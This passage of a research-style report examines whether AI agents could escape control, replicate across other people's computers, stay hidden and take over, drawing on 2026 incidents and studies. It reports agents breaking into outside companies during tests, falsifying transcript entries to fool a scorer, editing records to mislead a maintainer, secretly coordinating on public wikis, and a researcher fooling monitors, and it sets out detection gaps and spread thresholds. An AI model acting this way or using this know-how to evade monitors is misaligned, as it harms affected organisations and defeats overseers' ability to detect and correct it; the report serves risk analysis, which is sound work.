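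Others emphasise how the tests were set up. Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models were told to attack and wrongly told that nothing they could reach was real. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what happened at AISI "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way its owner never intended. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins calls OpenAI's first announcement publicity first and an admission of fault second. He criticises how OpenAI presented the break-in, which Hugging Face had reported before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved.

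The best evidence for the configuration explanation comes from OpenAI's later experiments. When researchers repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, the models could become more than a hundred times less likely to break into outside systems. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on how the models are set up and that developers can do a lot to reduce it. But OpenAI describes some of these results as preliminary, and even a rate a hundred times lower could produce incidents when a company starts tens of thousands of agents at once.

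The configuration of the test environments explains Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. An open connection put Claude in contact with real companies by accident, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws to get onto the internet. Configuration also explains how the agents could reach outside companies better than it explains how they behaved. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, and many of OpenAI's agents acknowledged that they were attacking an outside company. Developers can fix a particular fault, but they cannot expect every future task to be solvable and every sandbox to be secure. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

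There is good evidence for seeing these incidents as a warning shot about AI agents escaping, cooperating and breaking into other systems. There is much weaker evidence that AI systems are trying to get free of human control, since the agents used nearly all their new access to look for ways to pass a test. Still, a future agent might have a reason to copy itself if it were blocked on a task that needed more computing power.

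Better models might make such incidents rarer. Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that its newest model was the only one of the three to stop after identifying its target as real, but cautions against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. AISI's results are less encouraging, because Mythos 5 was responsible for nearly all the unauthorised actions in its tests despite being newer than Opus 4.7.

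## Could a spreading AI system avoid being noticed?

A few AI agents can escape notice for days or weeks, and several did in 2026. Staying hidden while spreading to many machines is much harder, especially once people start looking. METR concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could not do this in early 2026, but expected them to get closer within months.

### Three kinds of information control

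People use "information control" to mean three different things. An AI system might alter records, so that the logs no longer match what happened. It might keep alarms from going off, or set off so many that nobody reaches the important one. Or it might mislead the people who decide what to do, who can draw the wrong conclusion even from accurate records.

There was some sign of each in 2026. In the July incident at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. On alerts, Axios reports that the 956 stored secrets the agents read on OpenAI's own systems included credentials for its security monitoring tool. An intruder who controlled the monitoring could in principle silence it, but in this case OpenAI's monitoring revealed the agents'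 activity.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that an AI agent tried to mislead the maintainer of an open-source project to which it had submitted code. When a person publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer still refused the code. Another member of the public, who suspected that the code was malicious, opened it only in an isolated environment.

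Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, expects the third kind to become the most important. In September, he told a US Senate subcommittee that people now act as managers to AI workers (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). If AI companies automate their research, he argued, people will be more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, and will rely on AI-generated explanations to understand what is happening. Such a board could be misled even if nobody falsified a log. A real board can send in outside auditors, so the danger is greatest if the auditors also depend on AI systems they can't check.

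### Why it might go unnoticed

People can't tell which programs a server is running by looking at it, so those responsible for it rely on digital records, many of which the server itself produces. Some organisations have few records of any kind. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos told the same subcommittee that many small and midsize US utilities lack the staff, money and visibility to monitor their networks effectively.

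Setting up a copy of an AI model leaves signs. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual use of specialised chips, newly started AI programs and scanning of the network. But they point out that large transfers and running models are routine wherever people work with AI. The agents in their experiment also moved and set up the copies in different ways, so there was no single pattern to look for.

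The outside experts who told Live Science that such a transfer would look suspicious were thinking of a monitored company network. Moving hundreds of gigabytes would stand out in an accountant's office but might be routine in an AI data centre. This is a problem for defenders because the machines with the right chips are mostly in places where running an AI model is normal.

Human intruders already go unseen for long periods. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigates break-ins around the world. In its 2025 cases, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days, from a 2024 edition of the same report. For espionage, the 2025 median was 122 days. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, and because a standard policy is to keep logs for only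 90, the records of how they got in no longer existed by the time anyone looked.

These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so the true typical time could be longer. But an AI system that copies itself produces more detectable activity than a spy who stays inactive on one machine. Mandiant (2026) attributes the longer median largely to intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often on devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, that lack standard monitoring. Routers can't run a capable AI model, so the devices where human intruders stay hidden longest are poorly suited to a system that needs specialised chips.

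Air and colleagues compare detection times with the 30 to 60 minutes that each copy took in their experiment, and conclude that copies could appear faster than people could find and remove them by hand. That may be true of a badly monitored network, but copying is conspicuous, and the detection times are mostly for less conspicuous activity. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and those in AISI's tests were also conspicuous, and people discovered them within two or three days.

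An alert also has to reach someone who understands it. In June, OpenAI staff traced an alert to agents that were exchanging messages and decided the test could go on. A high volume of alerts makes this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless sessions. Staff would receive about 1,000 false alarms a day, and nearly every alert they dismissed without reading would be a false alarm.

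People can notice an AI system's activity without recognising what it is. In May 2026, OpenAI agents working on web research tasks began leaving answers for one another on public wikis, which are sites that visitors can edit. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes what happened on one of them, a small, dormant German wiki that volunteers run for programmers. The agents started posting there on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam. Two weeks later the agents came back and made about 13,000 edits in a week, and when they saw that someone was deleting pages, they made backup copies.

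The moderator had reacted sensibly within nine days, but had no reason to think the spam came from AI agents at a leading company. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that the activity then went undetected until late August, when outside researchers came across it. The agents had not needed to hide, because hardly anyone was reading the public website where all of this took place.

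### What would give it away

The best argument against long concealment is that a hidden system would have to keep many separate records consistent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) makes this argument about agents inside an AI company. Such an agent would have to deal with cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring at once. If anyone became suspicious, its transcripts, command history and records of which accounts it had used would all have to agree.

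Different people and companies hold these records. An agent with full control of one machine could change that machine's logs, but the cloud provider would still have its billing records and the network operator would still have its traffic data. The altered logs might even attract attention because they would no longer match the other records.

Some traces are hard to avoid because running a model uses physical resources. Air and colleagues report that the two chips needed for the larger Qwen model rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or about $3,600 to $5,800 a month. If the system rents the chips, somebody has to pay. If it takes over someone else's chips, the owner loses the use of them and still pays for the electricity.

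One extra copy would be easy to miss at a company that spends billions on computing. A thousand copies would cost around $4 million to $6 million a month at the same prices, and the finance department might question that expense even if the security team noticed nothing. So the argument that physical traces would expose the system is weak for a single copy and gets stronger as the system grows.

The chance of discovery also grows with each risky action, such as logging in to a new machine. Suppose that each one has a 1 per cent chance of leading to discovery, and that these chances are independent. After 20 actions the chance of discovery is 18 per cent, and after 200 it is 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The result is the same whether one copy takes all 200 actions or ten copies take 20 each. A system that must keep spreading would therefore have trouble staying hidden even if it were very careful.

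The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that each action or copy has an independent chance of being discovered. If nobody monitors a network, the chance of discovery there may be close to zero however many actions the system takes. Copies of the same model will also tend to behave alike, so if the defenders' methods miss one, they may miss them all.

The similarity between copies also helps defenders once they have found one. They can study its files and the traces it leaves, then search for the same things elsewhere. In 1988, researchers used captured copies of the Morris worm to work out how to stop it. In 2026, one alert at AISI led staff to review every run of the test, and they found problems in several others. A large operation can also leave a long trail, like the log from which Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack. The set-ups in Air and colleagues' experiment varied,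 which suggests that one copy would not be a perfect guide to the others, but at least the weights would be identical.

Defenders also have AI, which helped Hugging Face find the July intrusion. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later ran its automated review system on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged activity in them. This result is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI already knew that the records contained misbehaviour. A fair test would also count how many harmless sessions the system flags.

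AI seems to help whichever side has the better model, the hider or the searcher. METR had agents carry out a hidden task alongside an ordinary one while another model reviewed their actions, and found that detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. This should usually help defenders on the open internet, because a system spreading there would probably run on an open-weight model, and defenders can pay to use stronger ones. Inside an AI company, though, the agent under suspicion may itself be the strongest model available, a problem the company in *AI 2027* faces.

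### What METR found inside four companies

The most direct evidence on hiding comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents at these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how well such a deployment could withstand the companies' security and monitoring.

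It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. In its later progress report, METR specified that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The agents' uneven abilities explain much of this. When they could easily check their own progress, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. Agents can practise writing software by trying again until the program works, but an agent that is hiding may be shut down after its first mistake. 80,000 Hours reports that when METR asked Anthropic's best internal models to tell effective plans for avoiding the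 company's monitoring from ineffective ones, they did little better than chance.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. A rogue deployment in early 2026 would therefore most likely have been an attempt to get more computing power for a task.

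To test whether a model would have the opportunity to start a rogue deployment, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one that wanted to. He could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could also have read his notes and brainstorming. A person can plan silently, but the most advanced models had to work through hard problems in written text, which a monitor can read. METR therefore judged that it would be very hard for current models to do what Rein did.

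80,000 Hours reports Rein's own estimate that a badly misaligned model would probably get away with any particular action, but would have to take so many that it would be caught within days, or at most weeks. It might use that time to make later sabotage easier, though Rein expected the company to find and undo most of these preparations afterwards.

This is one expert's judgement about one company, and METR acknowledges limits in the wider study. It was a pilot, and any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned only the removals it thought mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR also depends on good relations with the companies. It says this influenced which removals it contested, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very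 relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

The report is also old for this field. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months", and the July incident came four months after its assessment ended. In that incident, about 1,200 agents worked together for days without OpenAI's approval. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's findings, because nobody at OpenAI was looking for the agents until an alert on 19 July.

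The incident shows how much METR's conclusion depends on a company knowing it has something to investigate. In early July, OpenAI had accidentally wiped the agents' first message board during a security response whose leaders did not know the board existed. Agents soon built a new one.

METR's reassurance also depends on monitors being able to read a model's reasoning, and that may not last. At the Senate hearing, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, according to Liu. He was referring to an OpenAI model. Researchers found last year that its reasoning was not entirely in English and not fully understandable. One such model doesn't refute METR's finding that the best models at the four companies did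 their hard reasoning in natural language. But if that changed, a model could plan as privately as Rein did.

### What silence proves

Nobody has reported finding an AI system that had secretly copied itself across other people's computers. The lack of reports is reassuring only to the extent that people would have been likely to find such a system.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 networks contain a hidden AI system, and that a search has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one and never raises a false alarm. If it finds 50, there are 950 networks where it found nothing, and 50 of these still contain a hidden system. The probability that any one of the 950 contains a hidden system has fallen from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent.

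The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If p is the probability of a hidden system before the search and d is the chance that the search would have found it, then after a search that finds nothing the probability is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With the same illustrative starting point of 10 per cent, better searches give these results:

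| Chance that the search would have found a hidden system | Probability of a hidden system after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A poor search that finds nothing barely lowers the probability that a hidden system exists, while a very good one nearly rules it out. The probability doesn't rise in any row. It is therefore a mistake to become more convinced that a hidden system exists because nobody has found one, even though a skilful system would be hard to find.

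Repeating a search helps only if the new search could find a system that the earlier one missed. If the probability that a hidden system exists starts at 10 per cent, three independent searches that each have a 50 per cent chance of finding it would, if they found nothing, lower that probability to about 1.4 per cent. But if half of hidden systems are in places that no search examines, the probability can never fall below about 5.3 per cent, however often people search everywhere else.

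The chance of detection also depends on how many copies are running and how capable the system is. Thousands of copies would use a lot of chips, electricity and network capacity, so if nobody has noticed such a network, that is fairly good evidence that none exists. The lack of detection is much weaker evidence against small groups of copies on neglected machines. It is weakest against a system far more capable than any that people have tested, because nobody knows how well such a system could hide.

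Researchers rarely know the value of d for a real search, but known cases give a rough idea. When Anthropic first searched its test records for break-ins at real organisations, it found three of the four incidents now known. That suggests a detection rate of at most 75 per cent on this small sample, and a lower one if other incidents remain undiscovered. This search was also far easier than searching strangers' computers would be, because Anthropic had a record of everything the models did.

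For much of 2026, nobody was looking for cases of models hacking real systems during testing. Anthropic reviewed its records because OpenAI had disclosed the July incident, and Axios reports that Meta also disclosed such hacking by its models in the following weeks. The lack of such reports before July was therefore weak evidence that models rarely did this. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

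Someone may also find a problem and not tell the public. Collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* counts about 18,000 posts by agents, and its researchers believe OpenAI had discovered the activity before they did. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, writes that OpenAI stayed quiet about the activity for weeks before acknowledging it. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Senator Andy Kim told the September hearing that many more incidents may never become public.

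## How many computers could it take, and how fast?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many computers a spreading AI system could take, and the published figures vary widely. In a laboratory test, the worm that Guan and colleagues built copied itself to an average of 20 machines in a week. A simulation by Palisade Research, which ran the replication experiment of May 2026, produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Much of the difference arises because the laboratory network had 33 machines, while the simulation had no limit on targets.

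### What a copy needs

A full copy of an AI system needs enough chip memory and disk space for the model's weights. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, the larger Qwen model, at about 119 gigabytes, ran on two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the smaller models ran on one. They note that two of the smaller models are below the size limit that the research group Epoch AI uses for high-end consumer graphics cards, so some home computers might be able to run them, though the researchers did not test this.

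The weights also have to reach the machine. Sending 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. In the experiment, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes.

The main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable machines that have the right chips, as Air and colleagues acknowledge. Machines with those chips may be better protected, since people who own expensive chips have more reason to secure them.

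### Full copies and lightweight copies

An AI agent can also spread without its weights. A lightweight copy contains little more than the agent's instructions and stored memory, and it can run on almost any computer because the model it uses runs on someone else's hardware. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes one way agents could do this, by stealing the digital keys that customers use to access a commercial model and running more agents with them.

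Lightweight copies could spread to far more machines than full copies, but they depend on whoever runs the model. If they all use one company's model, that company can cut them off wherever they are, as long as it can tell them apart from its ordinary customers. Full copies don't depend on any company's service, so people have to find and remove each one separately.

In Guan and colleagues' test, the worm ran its model on machines with suitable chips, and copies on weaker devices sent requests to those machines. Only 5 of the 33 machines on the network counted as having suitable chips. The worm's 88 per cent success rate at copying itself came from runs in which a shared pool of chips ran the model for every copy, so new copies did not have to set one up. In a separate test with real chips attached, the worm set up a complete copy, including the model, in 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

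No single company could switch off this kind of worm. But if people removed every machine that ran the model, the copies on the weaker devices could do nothing.

Instructions can even spread between agents that people are already running, so no new agents have to be started. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) followed 318 agents that picked up such instructions over 12 runs. Just over half of the agents passed the instructions to nobody, and the most prolific fifth accounted for 69 per cent of all transmissions.

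### The threshold for growth

Any spreading program grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. A simple formula for that average is

R = a × p × s × L

where a is the number of machines that each copy attacks per hour, p the chance that an attack on a suitable machine succeeds, s the share of attacked machines that are suitable, and L the number of hours a copy runs before removal. If R is below 1, the spread dies out. If R is above 1, the spread can grow until one of the four numbers changes.

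Suppose each copy attacks one machine an hour, roughly the pace in Air and colleagues' experiment. The table shows how long a copy would have to survive for R to reach 1 at three of the experiment's success rates.

| Success rate (p) | Every machine is suitable | 1 in 100 is suitable | 1 in 1,000 is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17 hours | 69 days | 1.9 years |
| 33% | 3 hours | 13 days | 126 days |
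| 81% | 1.2 hours | 5 days | 51 days |

With a success rate of 33 per cent, a copy would need to last three hours if every machine were suitable, but about 126 days if one in 1,000 were. For comparison, human intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected for a median of 14 days.

The success rates are the least realistic part of this illustration, because they come from easy laboratory targets. If the success rate against real machines were 1 per cent, and one machine in 1,000 were suitable, a copy would have to survive for more than 11 years.

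The other numbers could change too. A system that could identify suitable machines in advance would waste fewer attacks, which would raise s. Air and colleagues did not test this kind of search at scale. A copy might also attack several machines at once, which would raise a. But s falls as the system runs out of suitable machines, and L falls once defenders know what to look for.

The formula explains much of the dispute between Palisade's director and outside security experts over what the replication experiment means. Both sides can accept every result of the experiment and still disagree, because the spread also depends on the machines available. It grows within hours if suitable machines are plentiful and poorly defended, but dies out if they are scarce and well defended. Nobody has measured a, s or L for an AI system on the open internet, so the formula cannot be used to settle which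 side is right or to forecast an outbreak.

Even if all four numbers were known, chance would matter. When R is below 1, a spread that starts from one copy still produces an average of 1/(1 − R) copies in total, counting the first. If R is 0.9, that is ten copies. When R is above 1, the spread can still fail early. If R is 1.5 and new copies appear at random, about 42 per cent of outbreaks that start from a single copy die out.

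### A very fast worm and a very persistent one

The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to CAIDA (2003), a research group that measures the internet. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could.

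Slammer was 376 bytes long, so a copy fitted into a single message. During its early growth, each copy sent about 4,000 of these messages a second to random addresses, without waiting for replies. If 75,000 machines were vulnerable among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, about one message in 57,000 reached a vulnerable machine. Each copy would then have infected a new machine about every 14 seconds, and the number of infected machines would have doubled about every ten seconds, which is close to what CAIDA reported.

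Slammer therefore grew despite a very small s because its a was very large. An AI system that attacked one machine an hour would need six and a half years to attack 57,000 machines. It would also have to copy far more data, since the larger Qwen model's weights are over 300 million times the size of Slammer.

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, spread more slowly but lasted for years. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just fixed, but a third of machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. It infected up to 9 million computers, according to Trend Micro's *Examining CONFICKER/DOWNAD's Impact on Legacy Systems*.

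Security companies, researchers and internet authorities formed a group that took over or blocked the web addresses Conficker's creators used to send it orders. This largely worked, and the creators abandoned the worm, but *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by about 37 per cent a year. National clean-up campaigns had no visible effect, and infected machines seemed to be cleaned up even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

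Conficker's copies lasted a very long time, but their number kept falling because fewer and fewer machines were vulnerable. An AI system whose copies survived for years would also stop growing if it ran out of suitable machines, but people might still have to remove it one machine at a time.

A full copy of an AI system would probably be easier to notice than the Conficker worm, because it would use expensive chips, while Conficker did very little on most machines after its creators lost control of it.

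Installing one fix protected a machine against Slammer. An AI worm could also be harder to stop because it can look for a different flaw, including one made public after its model was trained. In Guan and colleagues' test, the worm used public security notices to attack three machines with flaws of this kind, and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Fixing any one flaw would leave fewer machines open to attack, but would not stop such a worm altogether.

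### How many suitable machines are exposed?

Nobody has published a count of the machines that an AI system could both break into and run on. The closest figures are for computers running Ollama, a popular program for running language models on personally controlled hardware. Ollama is meant to be reachable only from the machine it runs on, but many owners open it to the internet, often without a password.

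| Source | Period | Machines found |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 293 days of scanning | 175,108 in total, about 23,000 of them persistent |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 that required no login |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | About 25,000 |

The largest total comes from *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys. The total includes every machine seen at any time during the study, and 36 per cent of them appeared only once. Some may be duplicates, because many were on home or telecom networks, where a computer's internet address can change. Asghari and colleagues warn that counting addresses can overstate the number of machines tenfold within days.

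The persistent group of 23,000 is therefore a better guide to how many machines are available at once. It is similar to the April figure from *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives a lower count, which covers only machines where anyone could use the model without logging in.

An AI system that can put questions to a model on an exposed machine can't necessarily install new software there, so it may not be able to take the machine over. Most of these machines also seem to run small models. The most common size range in SentinelLABS' data was 8 to 14 billion parameters, usually in a compressed format that stores each parameter in 4 bits. In that format, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 7 gigabytes. A machine bought to run it may have far too little memory for the 119-gigabyte model.

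About 5,000 of the machines were both highly capable and highly available, reachable 87 per cent of the time on average. These are more plausible hosts, although SentinelLABS did not test whether they could run a model as large as those in the Palisade experiment.

The number of suitable machines could also be higher than these counts, which leave out machines with powerful chips that do not run Ollama. Some of those will have other flaws. The number would grow further if small models became good enough to spread by themselves. In the Fudan University test, a model with 14 billion parameters has already copied itself, though only to a machine it could log in to.

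Exposed machines also weaken the main safeguard against lightweight copies, a provider's ability to cut off access to its model. SentinelLABS warns that outsiders can use the models on these machines without payment or monitoring. An agent that relied on them would not depend on any one company, though the models would be much weaker than the best commercial ones.

### How realistic is the 13,000-copy simulation?

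Palisade's public simulator uses the copying times and success rates from its experiment and lets each copy make more. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator has an unlimited supply of targets, and a simulated run with Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours. Palisade calls this an upper limit because its test was much easier than a real attack.

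To grow from one copy to 13,000 in twelve hours, the number of copies has to double about every 53 minutes. Another twelve hours at that rate would produce about 169 million copies. Guan and colleagues say the classes of chip used in their tests have shipped in the millions, so the simulated spread would run out of hardware long before the end of the second day, even if it could break into every suitable machine in the world. With only the 23,000 persistent machines that SentinelLABS found, it would run out less than an hour after reaching 13,000.

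Opus was installing a Qwen model rather than itself, so real copies would have had Qwen's abilities. The simulated total also requires later copies to spread about as well as Opus. If every copy instead had the larger Qwen model's success rate of 19 per cent and made one attempt every 50 minutes, there would be about a dozen copies after twelve hours.

The simulation shows how quickly repeated doubling adds up when nothing gets in the way, but it is a poor guide to how an AI worm would spread on a real network. The available measurements don't show repeated doubling. Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of its 33 machines, because working out how to attack each one required hundreds of calls to the model. Its growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as the remaining machines were harder to break into. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the number of affected agents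 also rose roughly linearly, because there were fewer and fewer unaffected agents left to reach.

Guan and colleagues' test made spreading easier in some ways than it would be in practice. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and no internal barriers divided the network. The shared pool of chips may also have made the worm faster. But the worm ran on a small model from 2025, and a worm using a newer model would probably spread faster. A network of 33 machines is too small to show whether growth would speed up with thousands of targets.

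### Could a large group grow where a small one would die out?

So far, each copy has had the same chance of success however many others there are. Crawley and Tanaka examine what would happen if copies worked together. They start from a version of the same threshold. A group of independent agents grows only if

κq > μ

where q is the chance that an agent's attempt to add more agents succeeds, κ the average number it adds when it succeeds, and μ the share of agents lost in the time that one attempt takes. The size of the group makes no difference, because gains and losses rise together.

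In the second model, the agents share discoveries and make each attempt jointly, so a larger group is more likely to succeed. A group below a critical size therefore shrinks, while a group above it grows, even though its individual agents are no more capable. A similar pattern, which ecologists call the strong Allee effect, occurs in animals that survive better in large groups.

Crawley and Tanaka give an example with invented numbers. A group of 16 agents succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts but would need to succeed in 20 per cent to replace its losses. Each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent, but that is enough for a group of more than about 463 agents to grow. A company that had tested 16 agents and watched the group shrink could wrongly conclude that the model was safe in groups of any size.

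The result depends on some generous assumptions. It assumes that losses stay at the same share of the group however large it gets, although Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that a larger group might be easier to detect. It also assumes that suitable hardware never becomes scarce, and that each successful joint attempt adds agents in proportion to the size of the whole group, as if one break-in opened the way for everyone. This last assumption might hold inside an AI company or a large cloud provider, where one set of stolen credentials can give access to many machines. It fits the open internet less well, because thousands of separate owners each have their own defences.

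Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing group of agents is near such a threshold, and there is little data to check whether one is. They note that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks only cover teams of up to 16 agents.

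## Would controlling many computers give an AI system control over people?

If an AI system overcame all the obstacles described so far and was running on thousands of other people's computers, it would have a workforce, probably an income, and the means to cause disruption. To take over, it would also need people to obey it or be unable to stop it, and controlling computers would not by itself achieve either. The better arguments that an AI system could take over rely on people handing over authority, and they apply more to a system inside an AI company than to one scattered across the internet.

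### What the copies could do

Each copy could work around the clock. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of METR's analysis of "rogue replication", METR found no decisive barriers to AI agents multiplying on a large scale outside human control, potentially until they matched millions of human workers. The agents could pay for their hardware through crime, such as email fraud against businesses. At the prices Air and colleagues give, a copy that rented its own chips would need to earn no more than many skilled remote workers do.

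The machines that researchers have found would support a much smaller workforce. SentinelLABS counted about 5,000 powerful computers that were usually online. With one copy on each, the system would have as many workers as a fairly large company. Karnofsky's takeover scenario has 300 million copies, 60,000 times as many. A machine might run several copies, and the survey missed some suitable machines, but even if these raised the number of copies 100-fold, it would still be far below Karnofsky's figure. Intelligence matters more than numbers in Bostrom's scenario, but a model small enough to run on stolen machines would probably not be the most intelligent one available.

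An AI system could also act through people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports the view that a system that thought faster and better than people could probably take over someone's mind through a text-only terminal. If so, even permission to send emails would give it great power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that participants in persuasion tests have little at stake. In one study, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others had to give up a £20 bonus to charity.

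AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that there is no reason to put the limit at the human level. It argues that someone who had only met the people of one village would not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. Neither side has tested the kind of system they disagree about.

An AI system could recruit people for some tasks without being especially persuasive. If it contacted a million people and one in 10,000 agreed to help for money, it would have 100 accomplices who could sign contracts and rent buildings for it. Recruiting willing strangers would not help it much to take control of an army or a government, because it would have to win over particular people, often several at once.

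Some computers also control physical equipment. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that AI systems may cause breakdowns in the stock market, the power grid or supply chains that set off further breakdowns. A system able to do this could make threats, as criminals already do when they lock a hospital's files and demand payment. But cutting off a city's electricity is much easier than governing the city, and making a threat would reveal the system's presence.

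### What people could still refuse

Criminals have controlled millions of computers through botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. Botnets have earned their owners money through spam, fraud and stolen passwords, but have never made them rulers. The creators of one botnet, Conficker, eventually abandoned it. Botnets are an imperfect comparison for an AI system, because copies of a capable AI model could plan for themselves. An ordinary botnet can only carry out orders, so a few human criminals have to do all the planning. But controlling people's computers still would not give the AI copies authority over those people.

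Computers also depend on people for electricity, new chips and repairs. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records one sceptic's argument that AI systems cannot survive or reproduce without human infrastructure, and that superintelligence will probably arrive before this changes. On this argument, if civilisation collapsed, such a system would die out and some people would survive. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI system would kill everyone soon after escaping. It is a weaker reason to doubt that one could take over, because human rulers also depend on the people they rule.

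The study also reports the argument that a runaway system would need more energy and materials than the Earth can provide. That may be true of the most extreme scenarios, but a system would need far less to gain power over people.

The protection that people get from being needed could also run out. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyses this mathematically. It concludes that laws and agreements can be relied on to protect people only while

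D + C > H

where D is what the AI system would lose without people, C is what a conflict would cost it, and H is the share of resources that people need. Suppose that people need 20 units, that the system would lose 15 without their work, and that a conflict would cost it 10. The total of 25 is more than 20, so the system does better by leaving people alone. If robots took over most of the work and D fell to 5, the total would be only 15, and the protection would fail.

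A system on stolen computers depends on people for everything it runs on, but owners cannot use that dependence as leverage if they do not know their machines are infected. People could cut power to a whole region to try to stop a hidden system, but the outage would harm them more than it would harm the system.

An openly hostile system would give companies and governments that normally compete a reason to work together, but they might still fail to get rid of it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says that tracking down a rogue AI system could be effectively impossible, and that one spread across personal computers would be much harder to shut down than one in a few data centres. But people could prevent a takeover without deleting every copy, as long as they kept the copies away from anything that gave them power. The Conficker worm, for example, survived for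 years without gaining any power over people.

### The "normal technology" position

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the most developed case that capable AI need not become powerful. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, over decades, with people still in control. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they divide the usual argument for disaster into two steps: growing capabilities give AI systems more power, and that power leads to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step. They say that people who worry about superintelligence doubt anyone can do this, and so try to ensure that very powerful systems have good aims.

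They argue that organisations already make an AI system prove itself in less important work before giving it access to important decisions. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody put it in charge of a factory.

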